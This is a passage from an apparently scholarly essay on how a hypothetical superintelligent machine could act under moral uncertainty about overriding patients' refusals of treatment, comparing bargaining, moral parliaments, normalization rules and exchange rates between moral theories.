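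The agent considers every act, including lotteries between acts, that no theory ranks below the disagreement point. For each theory, it subtracts the choiceworthiness of the disagreement point from that of the act, which gives the theory's gain, G. It then chooses the act with the largest credence-weighted product of gains:

N(A) = G₁(A)^C(T₁) × G₂(A)^C(T₂) × … × Gₙ(A)^C(Tₙ)

Changing the units in which one theory measures choiceworthiness multiplies every act's product by the same factor, so the model needs no exchange rate between theories. The result also doesn't depend on how finely the machine divides the theories. If it splits the welfare view into two identical versions, their exponents add up to the original 0.45 and the product stays the same.

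If Override and Defer are the only options, making Override more likely is worse on two of the views, and making it less likely is worse on the welfare view. No change improves on the disagreement point for every view, so the solution is the disagreement point itself, a lottery in which the machine overrides the refusal with a probability of 0.45. Greaves notes that the method always recommends the disagreement point when there are only two acts.

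With Advise available, the gains are 5, 2.5 and 3.5k, as in the table above. When k is 1, their weighted product is

N(Advise) = 5^0.45 × 2.5^0.20 × 3.5^0.35 ≈ 3.84

Replacing Advise with a lottery between Override (10 per cent) and Advise (90 per cent) lowers the product to about 3.37. Giving the 10 per cent chance to Defer instead lowers it to about 3.40. The product has only one peak, so Advise has a higher product than every other act or lottery. Raising k to 3 multiplies every product by about 1.47, so Advise still has the highest.

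Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that maximizing this product is equivalent to maximizing the expected logarithm of the gains. A logarithm grows ever more slowly, so the method favours acts that do fairly well by every theory over acts that do very well by one and badly by another. They find this odd as an account of hedging, though it looks good at first. If James is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare is the better cause, splitting his budget between them can be the best option by this method. But if the value of each cause rises linearly with spending, tossing a weighted coin and giving the whole budget to the winner is equally good by the same method. People who want to split their donations don't usually think a coin toss would do just as well.

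Partly for this reason, the 2019 draft tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, in which a rule puts the theories on a common scale. The version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024 says instead that bargaining is not obviously better than MEC, but "neither is it clearly inferior" (quoted in Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025, *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*).

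### What happens without an agreement

The model doesn't need k, but it needs a disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is unclear how to choose one. When two people bargain, there is usually some fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no such fact. Besides the lottery, they suggest a point that combines the worst available result for each theory. In the refused treatment case, this leads to the same choices as the lottery. They also mention doing nothing as a possible disagreement point.

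Doing nothing, which seems a natural disagreement point for a machine, settles the case before any bargaining begins. If the machine defers unless the theories reach agreement, both Override and Advise are worse than the disagreement point on the preference view and the rights view, so no agreement is possible and the machine defers. It would do so even if the rights view had a credence of 0.001 and the rest went to the welfare view. If the machine's default were to treat everyone, the welfare view would have the veto and the machine would override the refusal. The choice of disagreement point can therefore matter as much as the value of k. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that bargaining isn't completely immune to fanaticism, although it is more resistant than MEC.

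Greaves's slides mention another difficulty, which arises if the machine has a little credence in a theory on which all possible outcomes are equally good. That theory gains nothing from any act, so the weighted product is zero for every act and the method gives almost no guidance. The machine could leave out theories that are indifferent to everything, since they never favor one act over another. Leaving out a theory that strictly prohibits some acts would be much harder to justify, but such a theory may not fit the model either, because the model requires theories to value gambles as expected utility theory does.

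### How many decisions to settle at once

Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament that votes on pairs of options can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as My Favourite Option can. Voting on decisions one at a time can also lead to a series of choices that every theory considers worse than another available series. Settling all of an agent's decisions at once avoids these problems, but Newberry and Ord think it would make the parliament's decision impossibly complicated to work out. They suggest convening it for the kind of decision where it seems appropriate.

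Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same problem in their own model. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a budget either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The donation matters much more than the killing under utilitarianism, and the reverse is true under common-sense morality. The table gives the value of each combination of choices, with the utilitarian figure first.

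| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Under this method, if she treats these as two decisions, she should toss a coin for each, and the expected value is 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one, she should let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any choice of how much to include in one decision seems arbitrary, unless it includes everything.

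Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent should consider all the plans it can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily consider four combinations but couldn't plan the rest of her life in detail. A superintelligence could presumably consider far larger plans, so under this rule it would tend to bundle many decisions together.

Bundling decisions can expose people to being overridden when separate votes would have protected them. Suppose the machine can only override or defer, and a second population also refuses a treatment. This treatment does twice as much good as the first, worth 40 on the welfare view, and is half as intrusive, so deferring is worth 5 on the preference view and 5k on the rights view. Defer wins both times if the parliament votes on each population separately, but if it decides both cases together, the delegates can agree to treat the second population and leave the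 first alone.

| Delegates for | Two lotteries | The deal |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare view | 27 | 40 |
| Preference view | 8.25 | 10 |
| Rights view | 8.25k | 10k |

All the delegates gain, even those for the rights view. But members of the second population are treated against their will, and without being consulted, so that the machine will leave someone else alone. A believer in rights might reply that no delegate for that view could accept this deal, because one person's right may not be traded for another's. If so, the row for the rights view misrepresents it, and its delegates would have to refuse some trades that seem to advance their cause.

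### A lottery over people's rights

Under plurality voting, the machine makes the same choice between Override and Defer every time. If it has credence 0.45 in the welfare view and 0.55 in the rival view, the welfare view never prevails. A lottery weighted by credence would give the welfare view 45 per cent of the decisions, and the chance of an override would change gradually with the machine's credences instead of jumping when one side passes half.

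A lottery between moral theories is a strange way to decide whether to treat someone by force, even if it may be an attractive way to divide influence between the theories. Drawing lots can be fair when two patients need the same organ and have equally strong claims to it. But the lottery in the refused treatment case is between moral views, and the machine can't be unfair to a view by never acting on it, whereas patients can complain of unfairness. If the machine held a separate draw for each of a million people, it would treat about 450,000 of them against their will, and the only explanation it could give them would be the result of the draw.

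Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case. A runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless a bystander pushes George, who has a heavy backpack, into its path. The bystander has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires her to push him and 90 per cent credence in one that forbids it. On one version of their method, she should push him with a probability of 10 per cent. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

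Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, describe what happens when an agent repeats such a lottery. Suppose the agent always has a button that would shut down the internet forever, and that pressing it is the first choice of a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent. The agent will almost certainly not press the button after a single draw, but over a thousand draws the chance of at least one press is about 63 per cent. The agent could instead draw once to settle all its future behaviour, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would help in practice, because different teams might deploy many agents, each with its own draw. Updating an agent's credences could also lead to another draw.

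A machine can use bargaining without choosing at random. In a second version of Kaczmarek and colleagues' method, the representatives negotiate as though a lottery will follow, but the agent then takes the act the lottery would most likely have selected. The agent therefore doesn't push George. In the refused treatment case, the machine would choose Defer with two options and Advise with three. These results match those of Newberry and Ord's parliament.

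### Dividing resources between theories

Some philosophers treat moral theories as owners of property. In a 2022 report for the Happier Lives Institute, Harry Lloyd considers a donor with a 60 per cent credence that global health is the best cause and a 40 per cent credence that helping future generations is. Many people think she should divide her money 60 to 40, but under MEC she should usually give everything to one cause. Lloyd's property rights theory divides her resources among imagined representatives of the moral theories, in proportion to her credence in each. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another.

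Lloyd thinks this is better than Nash bargaining because a theory's attitude to risk doesn't reduce its share. Suppose the health theory is averse to risk and values a guaranteed donation more than a gamble with the same average. Under Nash bargaining, its representative would accept a worse deal to avoid the lottery that follows disagreement. In Lloyd's example, the donor then gives only half her money to health instead of 60 per cent. He sees no reason why her uncertainty about causes should have this result.

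Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, develops a similar method, which he calls internal bargaining. He imagines that a person divides herself into sub-agents, each committed to one theory and given a share of her time and money. If their priorities are unrelated, each spends its own share. If their plans would cancel out, they trade. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant later combined the two approaches. They give the example of Jane, who is torn between a theory on which she should fund fertility treatment and one on which she should fund contraception. If the representatives of these theories each spent half her money on their own cause, neither would achieve anything. Both representatives think that bed nets against malaria do some good, so they agree to spend everything on those.

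A decision about someone's body is harder to divide. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider dangling George's legs over the track, which would slow the trolley enough to save one of the two strangers. They say this would violate his right rather than half respect it. The machine could similarly divide the patients in proportion to its credences, treating 45 per cent and leaving the others alone, but each person it treated would suffer the full wrong.

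Another difficulty is that the machine can use its credences to decide how to divide what it owns, but not to determine what it owns. The donor's money is hers, so it makes sense for her to divide it among the theories she takes seriously. On the rights view, the decision about treatment belongs to the patient, so the machine has nothing to divide. Giving the representative of the welfare view 45 per cent of the decision therefore assumes that the rights view is false, while giving the patients the whole decision assumes that it is true.

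When a choice can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory's representative a lottery ticket instead of a share, with a chance of winning equal to the credence in that theory. Representatives can agree beforehand on what they will do if they win. Lloyd also considers giving a representative the right to make a particular decision and letting others pay the representative to use that right differently. Lloyd argues that a representative who harms the other theories then gives up the payment they would have made to prevent it. Each theory has more influence over the decisions that matter most by its own standards, and nobody has to compare stakes between theories.

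Plant thinks a lottery over an indivisible choice is unappealing because it ignores how much each theory has at stake. He prefers trades over time. Suppose someone has a 40 per cent credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and a 60 per cent credence that it is permissible. The sub-agents representing these views could agree that she will eat salad and do more charity work in return.

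A trade like this could work well for the machine. It could leave the refusal alone and, in return, devote more of its own effort to medical research or to treating people who want treatment. This would help make up for the loss on the welfare view without overriding anyone. The deal between the two populations is objectionable because it trades away other people's refusals, and the machine could avoid such deals by trading only its own time and resources. But it would have to adopt that restriction as a separate rule, because the bargaining doesn't produce it.

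### Agents trained under moral uncertainty

Ecoffet and Lehman tested voting between theories in simple computer agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. The agents moved around a small grid containing a version of the trolley problem. If the agent did nothing, a trolley hit between 1 and 10 people. The agent could reach a switch that sent the trolley towards one bystander, and in some versions it could push a large man onto the track. The utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counted only harm the agent caused.

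They compared two voting rules. Under Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each theory and has a budget of votes to cast for or against the agent's possible actions. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. The networks compete, each trained to get the best result for its own theory, so the rule has little in common with the Nash bargaining solution despite its name. Variance voting prevents tactical voting by using each theory's actual preferences as its votes, rescaled so that all theories have the same average variance.

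In the basic trolley problem, Nash voting selected the action favoured by the theory with the higher credence, whether the trolley was going to hit two people or ten, because each theory's network spent its whole budget on its preferred action. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with a single budget, the networks sometimes saved votes for the second, and the number of people began to affect the outcome. Under variance voting, the number affected the outcome even in the basic problem.

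Another test offered a compromise like Advise. The agent could push the man, switch the trolley towards two people, or let it hit X people. The scores were as follows.

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is more than 2, switching is second best on both theories. Apart from a few minor artefacts, agents under Nash voting switched only occasionally, and only when the networks had trained without knowing which theory they would face, which made tactical voting harder. Agents under variance voting switched whenever the credences were fairly close, and over a wider range of credences as X grew.

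Variance voting had its own weakness, because an option that neither theory ever favoured could change the result. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a large number of people, the agent often changed its choice from switching to doing nothing. The action was worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and only −10 on the deontological one, so it widened the spread of utilitarian values more, and the rescaling then shrank the utilitarian preference for switching. Adding the action did not affect Nash voting in this test.

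In these results, competition between the theories wasn't enough to produce compromise, even when a good one was available. Compromise appeared when the networks knew less about their opponents or when the rule forced them to vote sincerely. Newberry and Ord likewise rely on delegates who don't know how the vote will be decided. Networks that learn from experience might discover the real rule, so a designer of a moral parliament who wanted to hide it might have to train them with real lotteries and count the votes only after training.

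The experiments are small, with hand-written scores for each theory and a single training run for each variant, and some of the Nash voting runs were unstable. We can learn more from them about the voting rules than about how a capable machine would behave. Ecoffet and Lehman also warn, though they didn't test it, that one theory's network might learn to create situations in which another theory has a lot at stake, so that the other theory's network uses up its votes. In a superintelligence, this could create conflicts over people's choices that would not otherwise have arisen.

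### Whom the delegates represent

The delegates in these parliaments represent moral theories, not patients. The rights view has 35 delegates because the machine's credence in it is 0.35, however many patients believe in rights. The patients' wishes affect the outcome only through the value each theory places on respecting them. The delegates could therefore vote unanimously for Advise even if every patient opposed it.

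This limits what the comparison with politics can justify. Van de Poel objected that a calculation from one decision-maker's credences lacks the democratic legitimacy of a vote, and a vote among imagined delegates lacks it too. The people affected didn't choose the delegates, can't remove them and took no part in the negotiations. Even if the result is a reasonable compromise between the moral views the machine takes seriously, those people didn't agree to it.

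Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a designer could set the credences by surveying the people concerned. The number of delegates would then reflect what those people believe, as with the firefighting robot that Szabo and colleagues describe. But the credences would measure how popular each theory is, not how likely it is to be true. The delegates would also represent people's general moral beliefs, which may differ from their decisions about their own treatment, since someone can believe that only happiness matters and still refuse the treatment.

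## How comparisons between theories change the verdict

Nash bargaining gives the same result whatever units each theory uses, but MEC's verdict on the refused treatment depends on the exchange rate k. The table gives the totals for five values of k. All figures are illustrative.

| k | Override | Advise | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 9 | 11.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
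| 10 | 9 | 39.4 | 37 |
| 20 | 9 | 70.9 | 72 |

If the machine can only override or defer, the verdict changes at k = 2. If it can also advise, Advise has the highest total for every k from about 0.35 to 16.9. The machine therefore needs only a rough value of k if it can advise, but a fairly exact one if it can't. Either way, its builders need some account of what could make a value of k correct or mistaken.

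### Judgements that theories share

One way to compare two theories is to find something they agree on and use it as the common unit. Jacob Ross, Andrew Sepielli and Christian Tarsney have each proposed a version of this approach. The best argument for it is that some comparisons seem obvious. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian theory that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures. The two theories agree about humans, so it is natural to suppose that a human life has the same value on both. Someone who moves from the first theory to the second will think that more is at stake than before, but not that humans matter less.

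The welfare view and the rights view might overlap in a similar way. Suppose people's health also matters on the rights view, and a unit of welfare has the same weight on both views. Because the rights view is moderate, it permits the machine to override a refusal when the benefit is large enough. If an override requires a benefit of at least 50 units, a treatment worth 20 leaves Defer ahead by 30 on the rights view, and k is 3. If it requires only 30, Defer is ahead by 10 and k is 1. So we could estimate k by asking a believer in the rights view how much good would justify an override.

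The main objection is that two theories can agree about several cases, and each case may give a different exchange rate. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which favours the worse off. Annie and Betty will each live nine more years if they get a drug. Both theories imply that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one looks like a shared unit. Suppose that, for a prioritarian, the value of a life is the square root of its length in years. If the women are 16, saving one adds 9 on the utilitarian theory and 1 on the prioritarian theory, because the square root rises from 4 to 5. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units. If the women are 64, saving one still adds 9 on the utilitarian theory but only about 0.5 on the prioritarian theory, so the exchange rate nearly doubles.

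Tarsney's version avoids this by matching whole categories of reasons. If two theories both value beauty, an agent should assume that beauty counts equally on both unless she has a belief that explains why it doesn't. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes what a sceptic about comparisons denies. The same doubt affects the estimate of k, because the rights view's threshold shows how that view weighs rights against welfare, but not how much either matters compared with welfare on the welfare view. If the rights view gives a unit of welfare half the weight that the welfare view does, a threshold of 50 units makes k 1.5 instead of 3, and the machine overrides the refusal instead of deferring.

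### A universal scale of value

MacAskill and colleagues think a further fact could settle this. They compare an option's choiceworthiness to an object's mass. Many philosophers think an object has its mass in itself, and that this is why it is heavier or lighter than other objects. If so, it makes sense to imagine a world in which everything is twice as massive but all the comparisons between objects stay the same. Similarly, two theories could agree on every ranking and every ratio while one assigned twice as much choiceworthiness to every option. They call the theory with the higher values an amplified version of the other.

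Their argument that such theories exist starts with a woman who believes that the welfare of her family and friends matters more than the welfare of strangers, then becomes convinced that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might conclude that her family matters only as much as she used to think strangers did, or that strangers matter as much as she used to think her family did. Either way, she becomes a utilitarian and ranks all options in the same order. But the first conclusion might reasonably disappoint her, whereas the second might give her a sense of connection with people she has never met. If she is also unsure whether utilitarianism is true, the second version should have more influence on what she does, because more is at stake if it is true.

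On this account, k has a true value for any particular pair of theories, but the welfare view and the rights view each have infinitely many versions, and the machine has to divide its credence among them. Gustafsson objects that it has no basis for doing so. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support adding up welfare but don't establish how much a unit of welfare amounts to on a universal scale. He doubts that there could ever be a good argument for one version of a theory over an amplified version of it. If he is right, the account replaces an arbitrary exchange rate with arbitrary credences.

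MacAskill and colleagues think ordinary moral intuition can help. Suppose that on one prioritarian theory, an extra year of healthy life for someone in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism. That theory is much less plausible than one on which the two values are similar. They also suggest that people who change their moral beliefs should change them as little as possible. These considerations may rule out a k of a million or a millionth. It is harder to see how they could help us choose between a k of 1 and a k of 3, and the choice between Override and Defer depends on that difference.

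### Riedener's constructivism

Stefan Riedener constructs the comparison between theories from an agent's judgements about what to do when uncertain, rather than using the comparison to reach those judgements. As Gustafsson explains it, the method adapts a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If an agent's judgements about options satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the agent never prefers an option that is worse by some theories and better by none, then there is exactly one way to represent those judgements as maximizing expected value across the theories. That representation includes exchange rates between the theories. The method is attractive because it needs no mysterious facts about value beyond the agent's own consistent judgements.

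The objection to inferring exchange rates between moral theories from judgements about what to do is that this gets the explanation backwards. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Kate, who has a credence of 20 per cent in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of her money to the poor. It seems that she should donate, because so much is at stake if Singer is right. We don't infer the stakes from a prior judgement that she should donate. Gustafsson adds that many different sets of judgements satisfy the axioms, and that each gives its own exchange rates. A machine using this method would learn only that the exchange rate k is whatever makes its other verdicts consistent.

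The method still helps if some of those verdicts are easier to reach than others. Suppose the machine's credence is 0.70 in the welfare view, 0.20 in the preference view and 0.10 in the rights view. Someone might be confident that, with these credences, the machine should leave people alone if the treatment is worth only 5 units and treat them if it is worth 20. The first judgement implies that k is above 1.5, and the second that it is below 12. This range is too wide to settle the original choice between Override and Defer, but narrow enough to support Advise.

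### Carr's alternative

Carr proposed in 2020 to leave theories out of the calculation altogether. According to *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, which favours a generalization of this approach, the agent should have credences about how choiceworthy each option really is, whatever the true theory may be. It then multiplies each possible degree of choiceworthiness by its credence in that degree and adds up the results:

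E(A) = Σ Cr(the true choiceworthiness of A is λ) × λ

The main argument for this approach is that it doesn't require converting one theory's values into another's. All the possible degrees are degrees of one quantity, and the agent is unsure only how much of it each option has. People also often have moral doubts without a complete theory in mind. A doctor can wonder how bad it would be to ignore a patient's refusal of treatment without wondering whether utilitarianism is true.

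This might be less helpful for a machine that learns ethics from arguments for theories. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.45 to the claim that Defer is worse than Override by 20, 0.20 to the claim that it is better by 10, and 0.35 to the claim that it is better by 30. Defer is then ahead by 3.5 on average. MEC gives the same result when k is 3, and that value of k is now built into the number 30. If the machine accepts the last claim because people have a right to refuse, it still has to explain why the difference is 30 and not 10.

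### Scepticism about comparisons

Sceptics think that no value of k is correct. Makins separates two reasons for this. First, theories may have different conceptions of what makes an option choiceworthy, and no third theory converts one into the other. Second, even theories with the same conception can each use any unit, and nothing in the theories fixes how the units compare. Comparing the welfare view with the preference view raises at most the second problem, while comparing it with the rights view raises both.

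Another sceptical argument is that natural comparisons between theories often lead to absurd results. MacAskill and colleagues quote a case from Brian Hedden, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of average happiness counts the same as a unit of total happiness, an agent must support the policy unless more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident in average utilitarianism.

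MacAskill and colleagues answer that such cases show at most that some comparisons fail. People make others all the time. It makes sense to say that Laura used to think stealing from large companies was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous, or that killing animals is a much graver wrong if they have rights than if they don't. These examples count against the claim that no two moral views are comparable. But in each example, the views differ on a single question and share most of their other assumptions. The welfare view and the rights view disagree about what kind of thing matters, so a moderate sceptic could accept every example and still deny that k has a value.

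### Giving each theory an equal say

If k has no true value, the machine could set it by rule. One such rule is range normalization, which Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000. The machine rescales the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same under each, then maximizes expected choiceworthiness. Lockhart compared this to counting every voter equally, however strongly each one feels.

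The rule that every theory's values must span the same range has strange consequences as an account of how theories really compare. MacAskill and colleagues consider an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals. On a theory that counts only humans, the values of these worlds are 0, 100 and 100. On a theory that counts each animal as half a human, they are 0, 100 and 500. The rule rescales the second theory's values to 0, 20 and 100, so anyone who comes to care about animals must also conclude that people matter only a fifth as much as before. MacAskill and colleagues therefore defend such rules only for making decisions when theories cannot be compared. In that case there is no fact about the relative stakes for the rule to misrepresent, and it seems reasonable that no theory should have more influence than its credence gives it.

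They don't think equal ranges achieve this. Suppose a woman has a credence of 1 per cent in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong, and the rest in a utilitarian theory whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. The absolutist theory puts almost every act at the top or the bottom of its scale. If the ranges are equal, telling one lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as the agony of 10 billion people is on the utilitarian one. So she must not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001 per cent.

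Their alternative, which draws on joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, is variance normalization. The machine rescales the theories so that they all have the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. A theory that puts most options at the extremes has a large variance for its range, so this rule shrinks it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord support the rule with two arguments. In the first, each theory is a point whose coordinates are the values it gives to the options. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on any decision, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so theories with equal variance have equal influence.

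The second argument is based on voting power. It starts with an agent who has no idea how its credence will be spread across theories, and adds a tiny amount of credence to one of them. The extra credence will sometimes change the agent's choice, and the theory's gain is how much better the new choice is by that theory's own standards. Cotton-Barratt proved that only variance normalization makes this gain the same for every theory. Both arguments assume that theories ought to have equal influence. A believer in rights could answer that if that view is true, overriding people is so serious that the view ought to have more influence.

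### When the rules distort the decision

If the machine can only override or defer, both rules choose the option preferred by theories with more total credence. Each theory gives 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other, so Override gets 0.45 and Defer gets 0.55. Gustafsson notes that range and variance normalization always agree when there are only two options. Like My Favourite Option, they choose Defer and ignore the stakes. The totals would be the same whether the treatment were worth 20,000 units on the welfare view or a fiftieth of a unit. The rules are meant to make up for missing comparisons between theories, but here they also discard information that a theory gives about its own values.

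Normalizing each theory separately also removes the unit that the welfare and preference views share. The preference view has a range of 10 and the welfare view a range of 20, so giving them equal ranges doubles the value of a unit of satisfied preference relative to a unit of welfare. MacAskill and colleagues recommend normalizing comparable theories together to avoid this. If the two views keep their shared scale, which runs from 0 to 20, and the rights view gets the same range, k is exactly 2. Override and Defer then tie at 0.45 each, so the choice of which theories to group can determine the outcome.

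An option that nobody would choose can change the verdict as well. Suppose the machine could also place the whole population under permanent surveillance. This is worth 0 on the welfare view, 0 on the preference view and −30k on the rights view. No theory ranks it above either Override or Defer. But the rights view's values now run from −30k to 10k, so Override, at 0, is three quarters of the way up. With each theory rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the totals are:

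Override: 0.45 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.7125

Defer: 0.45 × 0 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.55

The machine now overrides the refusal because a much worse option, surveillance, is available. Adding this option has the same effect as reducing k from 2 to 0.5. Variance normalization also switches to Override when surveillance is added. The trained agents of Ecoffet and Lehman had the same weakness when a "doomsday" action was available. This is worrying in a superintelligence, which could think of many terrible things to do to people and would find ordinary coercion mild by comparison. Adding Advise removes the problem in this instance. Under range normalization, Advise gets 0.79 without surveillance and 0.82 with it, the highest total in both cases.

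MacAskill and colleagues distinguish narrow normalization, which uses only the options available in one decision, from broad normalization, which uses all possible options. Broad normalization would prevent surveillance from changing the verdict, because the comparison would include surveillance whether or not the machine could carry it out. It would also allow one decision to matter more than another on a given theory. But an agent would have to know how its options compare with everything anyone could conceivably do. Gustafsson adds that on some theories, such as total utilitarianism, there is no best or worst possible option, so the range is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version but say it would be reasonable to disagree.

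Another difficulty is that variance depends on how the agent counts its options. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, two theories both have a variance of 54 over four options. If the agent notices that the last option can be carried out in two equally good ways and counts it twice, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence. They propose giving each option a size, so that splitting an option splits its size and leaves the variance unchanged. Gustafsson objects that the sizes have no independent justification. He also points out that they don't help when the agent gains a genuinely new option that is just as good as an old one on every theory. The new option can still change the variance, although it gives the agent no reason to change its mind.

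### Theories that only rank

Normalization requires knowing how far apart a theory places its options. For theories that only rank them, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule. An option's score on a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and the machine averages these scores, weighted by its credence in each theory. If all three theories only ranked Override, Advise and Defer, the average scores would be −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the machine would defer. Advise does poorly because it ranks second on every theory, and its Borda score doesn't reflect that it comes close to first on the preference and rights views.

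The Borda rule is also sensitive to irrelevant options. If surveillance is available, the scores become 0.6 for Override, 1 for Advise and 0.75 for Defer, so the machine advises. The extra option helps the compromise this time, but it is still irrelevant to the decision. MacAskill and colleagues accept such reversals. They point out that a common complaint about the Borda rule in elections, that voters can exploit it by misreporting their rankings, does not apply to moral theories.

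*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* raises a different objection, that awarding points for rank treats a theory's options as though they were evenly spaced. A theory that only ranked giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school could not imply that bombing the school is much worse than giving $4,999, while giving $4,999 is only slightly worse than giving $5,000. The paper calls this absurd and suggests that rational people may not need to give such a theory any credence.

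The paper proposes that many theories have imprecise values. A theory might give an option's value as a range rather than a point, just as Chile's latitude is best given as a range from 17 to 56 degrees south. Someone who believes in rights could reject the table's exact ratio of nine to one and still hold that forcing treatment on people is far worse than urging them to accept it. This seems closer to what such people believe than either an exact scale or a ranking alone. But if a theory's ranges have no limits, a decision rule can exclude little except options that are at least as bad as an alternative on every theory and worse on some.

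### Gustafsson's proof

Gustafsson's argument against My Favourite Theory applies to all these rules. It shows that an agent avoiding comparisons between theories can end up following a plan that is worse according to every theory it takes seriously.

The proof can be adapted to the case of the refused treatment. Suppose the machine has a credence of 0.5 in the welfare view and 0.5 in the rights view, and is about to read a new argument that will raise one of these to 0.6, without knowing which. It will then have to choose between Override and Advise if the argument favours the welfare view, and between Defer and Advise if it favours the rights view. The values below are Gustafsson's, and the two columns need not share a unit.

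| Argument favours | Option | Welfare view | Rights view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare view | Override | 5 | 1 |
| Welfare view | Advise | 4 | 4 |
| Rights view | Defer | 1 | 5 |
| Rights view | Advise | 4 | 4 |

In each situation, the extreme option is slightly better according to the more credible theory. The machine takes that option under My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and narrow versions of both kinds of normalization. It therefore overrides human choices if the argument favours welfare and defers to them if the argument favours rights.

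If the welfare view is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of favouring it, because true theories are more likely to attract good arguments. The machine's plan then has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4, while a plan to advise in both situations would have an expected value of 4. The calculation is the same if the rights view is true. The machine can therefore know in advance that its plan is worse than advising in both situations, whichever theory is correct, without comparing value across the two theories.

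Gustafsson gets the same result in a longer version where the machine's options don't depend on which argument it reads, a feature that may seem odd. Someone could also reply that the machine should choose a plan at the start and keep to it. It would then have to disregard the new argument when it acted, and its decision would depend on options it no longer had. Gustafsson finds both consequences implausible.

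MEC avoids the problem as long as k stays the same. With k between 0.5 and 2, it picks Advise in both situations. With k at 3, it picks Advise in the first and Defer in the second, which is worse than advising both times according to the welfare view but better according to the rights view. Gustafsson still thinks that exchange rates are probably arbitrary, but concludes that MEC may be the best approach because even an arbitrary rate makes an agent's choices consistent with one another. This gives the builders of a machine a reason to fix one value of k rather than let a rule produce a new one for every decision, but it doesn't help them choose that value.

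### Averaging over an uncertain exchange rate

If the builders don't know k, it seems natural to treat it like any other unknown quantity and average over its possible values. Suppose the machine thinks that k is 1 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. The average is 10.9. Defer's lead over Override is 3.5k − 7 welfare units, so the expected lead is

3.5 × 10.9 − 7 = 31.15

The machine could equally well do the sum in rights units. One welfare unit equals 1/k rights units, which is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.01 with probability 0.1. The average is 0.901, and Defer's expected lead is

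3.5 − 7 × 0.901 ≈ −2.8

So the machine should defer if it calculates in welfare units and override if it calculates in rights units, even though its beliefs about k are the same in both cases.

This is a form of the two envelopes problem. Someone hands you one of two envelopes and says that one contains twice as much money as the other. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or half of x, which averages 1.25x, so you should swap. But the same reasoning would apply if you had started with the other envelope. The mistake is to treat x as a fixed amount, although it stands for the smaller sum in one possibility and the larger sum in the other.

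In the calculation with k, each method fixes one theory's unit and lets the other vary. If the welfare unit is fixed, a k of 100 means that rights matter a hundred times more than they otherwise would. This possibility has only a 10 per cent chance but dominates the average, so the machine in effect uses a k of 10.9. If the rights unit is fixed, a k of 100 means that welfare matters only a hundredth as much, which hardly affects the average, and the machine in effect uses a k of about 1.1. Fixing one theory's unit always favours the other theory, because an average of an uncertain ratio gives most weight to its largest values.

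On a universal scale, there would be a right way to do the sum, because the machine could fix the unit it is sure of. If it doubts only how bad it is to violate a right, it should fix the welfare unit, and if it doubts only how much welfare matters, it should fix the rights unit. A machine with both doubts would have to divide the 10 per cent between them. Defer then wins if the machine assigns more than about 0.8 of those 10 percentage points to the possibility that rights matter a hundred times more, so a small doubt about the scale is enough to bring back the problem of fanaticism.

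On a sceptical view, there is no fact about which unit is fixed, so neither calculation is better. The machine could use the geometric mean of k, which gives the same answer in either unit. That mean is about 1.6 here, so the machine would override. But the only reason to use the geometric mean is that it treats the units symmetrically, and it amounts to one more rule for choosing k.

### Testing a verdict across exchange rates

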